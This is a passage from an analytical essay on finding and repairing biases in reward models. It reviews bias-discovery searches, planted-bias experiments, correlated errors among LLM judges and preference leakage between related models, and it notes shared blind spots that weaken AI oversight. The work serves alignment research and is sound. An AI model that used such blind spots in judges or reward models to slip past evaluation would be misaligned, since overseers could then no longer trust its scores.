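The ties are a promising way to avoid needing descriptions. Suppose only one of two recipes has bullet points. When both are given as answers to a question about taxes, the reward model must score them equally, so it can't favour the bullet points. The same applies to every other difference between the recipes, including ones nobody could name. But a tie can only cover differences that occur in the data, and triple spaces probably don't. The reward model could also learn to ignore style in irrelevant answers but still reward it in relevant ones.

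Crome could share a blind spot with a discovery tool because it uses Gemini to change the quality of answers. If Gemini treated confident wording as part of accuracy, it would make the improved answers more confident, and the reward model would learn to prefer confidence. A discovery tool that used Gemini as its judge would probably not flag this preference as a bias.

To test how much the procedure depends on the language model, Srivastava and colleagues repeated it with Gemma-3-27B, a weaker open model, and measured accuracy on reWordBench. This benchmark alters prompts and answers in 23 ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text.

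| Reward model | Accuracy on reWordBench |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.0% |
| RRM, an earlier method that uses answers to other prompts | 64.7% |
| Crome with Gemma-3-27B | 67.9% |

Crome beat the other two on 18 of the 23 alterations with Gemma, compared with 21 with Gemini. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the method's strength therefore doesn't come only from the language model's knowledge. This is a reasonable conclusion about capability, but the result is weaker evidence about blind spots, because Google made both Gemini and Gemma and the 23 alterations are a fixed list.

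### What planted biases show about recall

Since nobody knows all the biases of a real reward model, Wang and colleagues planted some to see whether their search would propose them. They used three attributes that a simple text pattern can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and bulleted or numbered lists. They used the same reward model for both roles in the search, but when the attribute was present, they added a bonus to the score in one role and subtracted the same amount in the other. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects a reward.

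In the first test, Wang and colleagues kept the bonus for "Sure" constant and increased the noise. The language model still proposed the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. They infer that the model doesn't strictly propose what separates high scores from low ones. It may mention features that stand out, which would help it find conspicuous biases but probably not obscure ones.

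The second test varied how many of the sampled answers had the attribute, and the language model did poorly when almost none or almost all of them had it. Each point in these tests comes from only ten trials. If the search succeeded in five of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from 24% to 76%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. The experiment supports that conclusion but provides little evidence about other biases. All three planted biases are well known and easy to describe, so the results correspond to the first column of the invented example. The experiment also covers only the first proposals. Later rounds of variation can reach attributes that no sample contains, as they did with the triple spaces, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

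### Whether a stronger teacher rules out the teacher's own bias

In the search by Lai and colleagues, the same teacher model names the biases and writes the answers that test them, so the biases could belong to the teacher rather than the judge. Lai and colleagues reply that, if so, a weaker teacher should add more spurious biases, but they observed the opposite when they compared two sizes of GPT-OSS.

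| Teacher | Biases found in Llama-3.1-8B | Biases found in Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29 | 27 |

The pattern is clear only for Llama-3.1-8B. For the other judge, the GPT-OSS teachers differ by only two biases. Qwen2.5-72B found the most biases in both judges, although it is older than GPT-OSS-120B and generally worse at reasoning. The number of biases a teacher finds therefore doesn't simply increase with its capability.

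Even a clear pattern would have two possible explanations. A stronger teacher may be better at recognising real biases, or it may write more persuasive wrong answers whatever bias it is supposed to add, which would make more candidates raise the error rate and pass the test. Having a second teacher write new test answers from the first teacher's descriptions could distinguish these explanations, because a real bias of the judge should still raise the error rate.

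Lai and colleagues also argue that their teacher analyses reasoning instead of expressing preferences, so a judge's bias toward text from related models should not matter. But the teacher also writes the wrong answers, and four of the seven judges belong to the Qwen family, like the teacher. If those four favoured text from a related model, their error rates should have risen more than those of the other three. Their error rates rose by an average of 6.3 points, compared with 7.8 for the others. This supports Lai and colleagues' argument, though seven judges are too few for a firm conclusion.

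However, the argument about teachers concerns falsely reported biases, so it doesn't rule out a shared blind spot. A teacher could report only real biases and still miss a whole category of them. The counts don't show whether the three teachers found the same biases.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

An obvious precaution is to use one company's model to discover biases and another's to remove them. This helps only to the extent that different companies' models make different mistakes.

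In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which has 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

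Models from the same company agreed more, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face after the team accounted for other factors. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may have harmless causes. A wrong option can tempt any reader, and if the answer key is wrong, two good models that choose the right answer will count as making the same mistake.

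Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. For two models that are right 80% of the time on questions with four options, it is 0.8 × 0.8 for the correct answer plus 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 for the wrong ones, or about 0.65. If the models agree on 80% of the questions, κ is (0.8 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or roughly 0.4. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

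The team had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to exam-style questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation arises because better models are also more similar to good judges. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were still significant for all nine judges. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

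In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even though they compared each model only with those from other developers. If that continues, choosing a model from a different company will do less to avoid shared mistakes as models improve. The results are correlations, as they acknowledge, and nobody has yet made a model less similar to others without also changing its abilities.

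Several studies from 2026 look at judges specifically. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation φ, the panel is worth as many independent judges as

k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, φ was 0.44, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 2, independent judges. On three tests of whether one sentence follows from or best explains another, they were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. Shared difficulty explained at most about a third of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges.

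Choosing judges from different families made little difference. On one of the sentence tests, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. By the formula, two judges from the same family are worth 1.39 independent ones, and two from different families are worth 1.44. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are from different families. Mixing families helped more on RewardBench, where the difference in correlation was 0.11 instead of 0.05.

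Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report a lower average correlation of 0.21, so ten judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The most accurate judges in their study made more similar errors than the rest, even when they came from different providers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that using judges from different model families does not make their errors independent when they all receive the same prompt.

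Building the discovery tool on a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a cheaper type of grading model with LLM judges. In 82 of 83 cases where the cheaper model was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three LLM judges was the same wrong answer. These cases are not a random sample of errors, though, and the official label may be doubtful in some of them.

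All of these studies measure wrong answers and wrong verdicts, and none measures whether two language models overlook the same biases in a reward model. They are strongest as evidence about judges, since even if a discovery tool and a debiasing method use different judges, those judges will still often make the same mistakes about quality.

### When the judge is related to the author

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a bias that can arise when one language model writes training data for another. The second model may pick up the first's style, and a judge related to the first may then overrate the second.

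The team had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the same three language models judge the copies against one another. For each pair of judges, they compared the win rate a judge gave the copy trained on its own answers with the average win rate both judges gave that copy. If GPT-4o gives its copy 60% and Gemini gives the same copy 40%, the average is 50%, so GPT-4o's excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. The pair's score is the mean of this percentage and the one for Gemini's own copy.

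| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B copies | Qwen2.5-14B copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures only the difference between two judges, so the last row doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are free of the problem. The score would also be zero if both judges overrated both copies to the same degree. In that case, replacing GPT-4o with Llama as the judge would leave the bias in place and remove the only sign of it.

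Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge and the writer were related, using the Mistral copies and the judges GPT-4o and Gemini. The score was 23.6% when the two were the same model, 8.9% when they were different models from the same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and 2.8% when they came from different series by the same company. When the writer had learned from the judge's answers, the score was still 19% to 22%, so models with different names are not necessarily independent.

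The type of training mattered just as much. The 23.6% score came from copies that imitated complete answers. The score was 5.2% when the language models only chose between pairs of answers and the copies learned from those choices with DPO. Reward models also learn from pairs, so the lower figure may be the better guide for debiasing. But debiasing methods often have a language model rewrite one answer in each pair, which brings back that model's style.

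That style is hard for the judges to notice. When asked to identify their own copies' answers, the judges did at best slightly better than guessing, and often worse. A small classifier could tell the three sets of copies apart 82.4% of the time. Using a rewriter to remove stylistic habits lowered the score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test against human verdicts, instructions to the judge and paraphrasing didn't help. Correcting the judge's scores with held-out examples reduced the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

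### Separating discovery from repair

Researchers have tried parts of the obvious remedies, but apparently none in a controlled comparison of discovery and debiasing. Wang and colleagues used rewriters from three companies but didn't test a debiasing method, so their results can't show whether one would miss the same biases as their discovery tool.

A direct test of model families would use two of them for each task. These repair rates are invented:

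| | Family A writes the debiasing data | Family B writes the debiasing data |
|---|---|---|
| Family A finds the biases | 70% | 62% |
| Family B finds the biases | 61% | 69% |

The repairs do 8 points better on average when the same model family handles both discovery and debiasing. That difference measures the harm from using one family twice. It can't reveal blind spots that both families share, and the studies of correlated errors suggest there are many.

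Combining different kinds of tools should find more biases. On Skywork-V2-8B, the search in words and the search for gibberish found very different errors. But the tools are less independent than they seem, because researchers usually rely on a language model to name the features of a sparse autoencoder, and Adv-RM can't find errors that its two reward models share. Running several kinds of tools on the same reward model and comparing their lists would show which biases only one of them finds.

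People have already recognised biases that the tools described too narrowly, such as the general preference for invented details. Kohli estimates that panels of human raters are equivalent to 4 to 5.8 independent raters, about twice the figure for the language models, though this treats the raters as interchangeable. But human search is slow, and people who know the published lists will tend to look for the same biases. No study seems to have had people and an automated tool search the same reward model independently.

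Planting biases is the only direct way to measure the covariance, because the total is then known. Someone who works on neither the tool nor the repair could plant 40 biases, some easy to describe and some hard, and record which the tool finds and which the method repairs. The bonus that Wang and colleagues added to the scores wouldn't work, since a repair can't remove something outside the reward model. That person would have to train the biases into the model, for example by altering preference data. Even then, planted biases may be easier to find or repair than natural ones.

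The simplest remedy is to report the repair rate separately for each way of finding biases. In the invented example, the rate for the easy biases would be 80%, or 24 of 30. The rate for the hard biases would be unreliable because the tool found only two. If the true repair rate were 20%, there would be a 64% chance that the method repaired neither, so the report would often show 0%. Separate rates would at least make clear how little anyone knows about the hard biases.

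Developers could then report the overall repair rate as a range instead of one number. Suppose further searching confirmed repair rates of 80% for biases that are easy to describe and 20% for those that are hard to describe, but the relative size of the two groups was still unknown. If between 20% and 60% of all biases were hard to describe, the overall rate would be between 44% and 68%.
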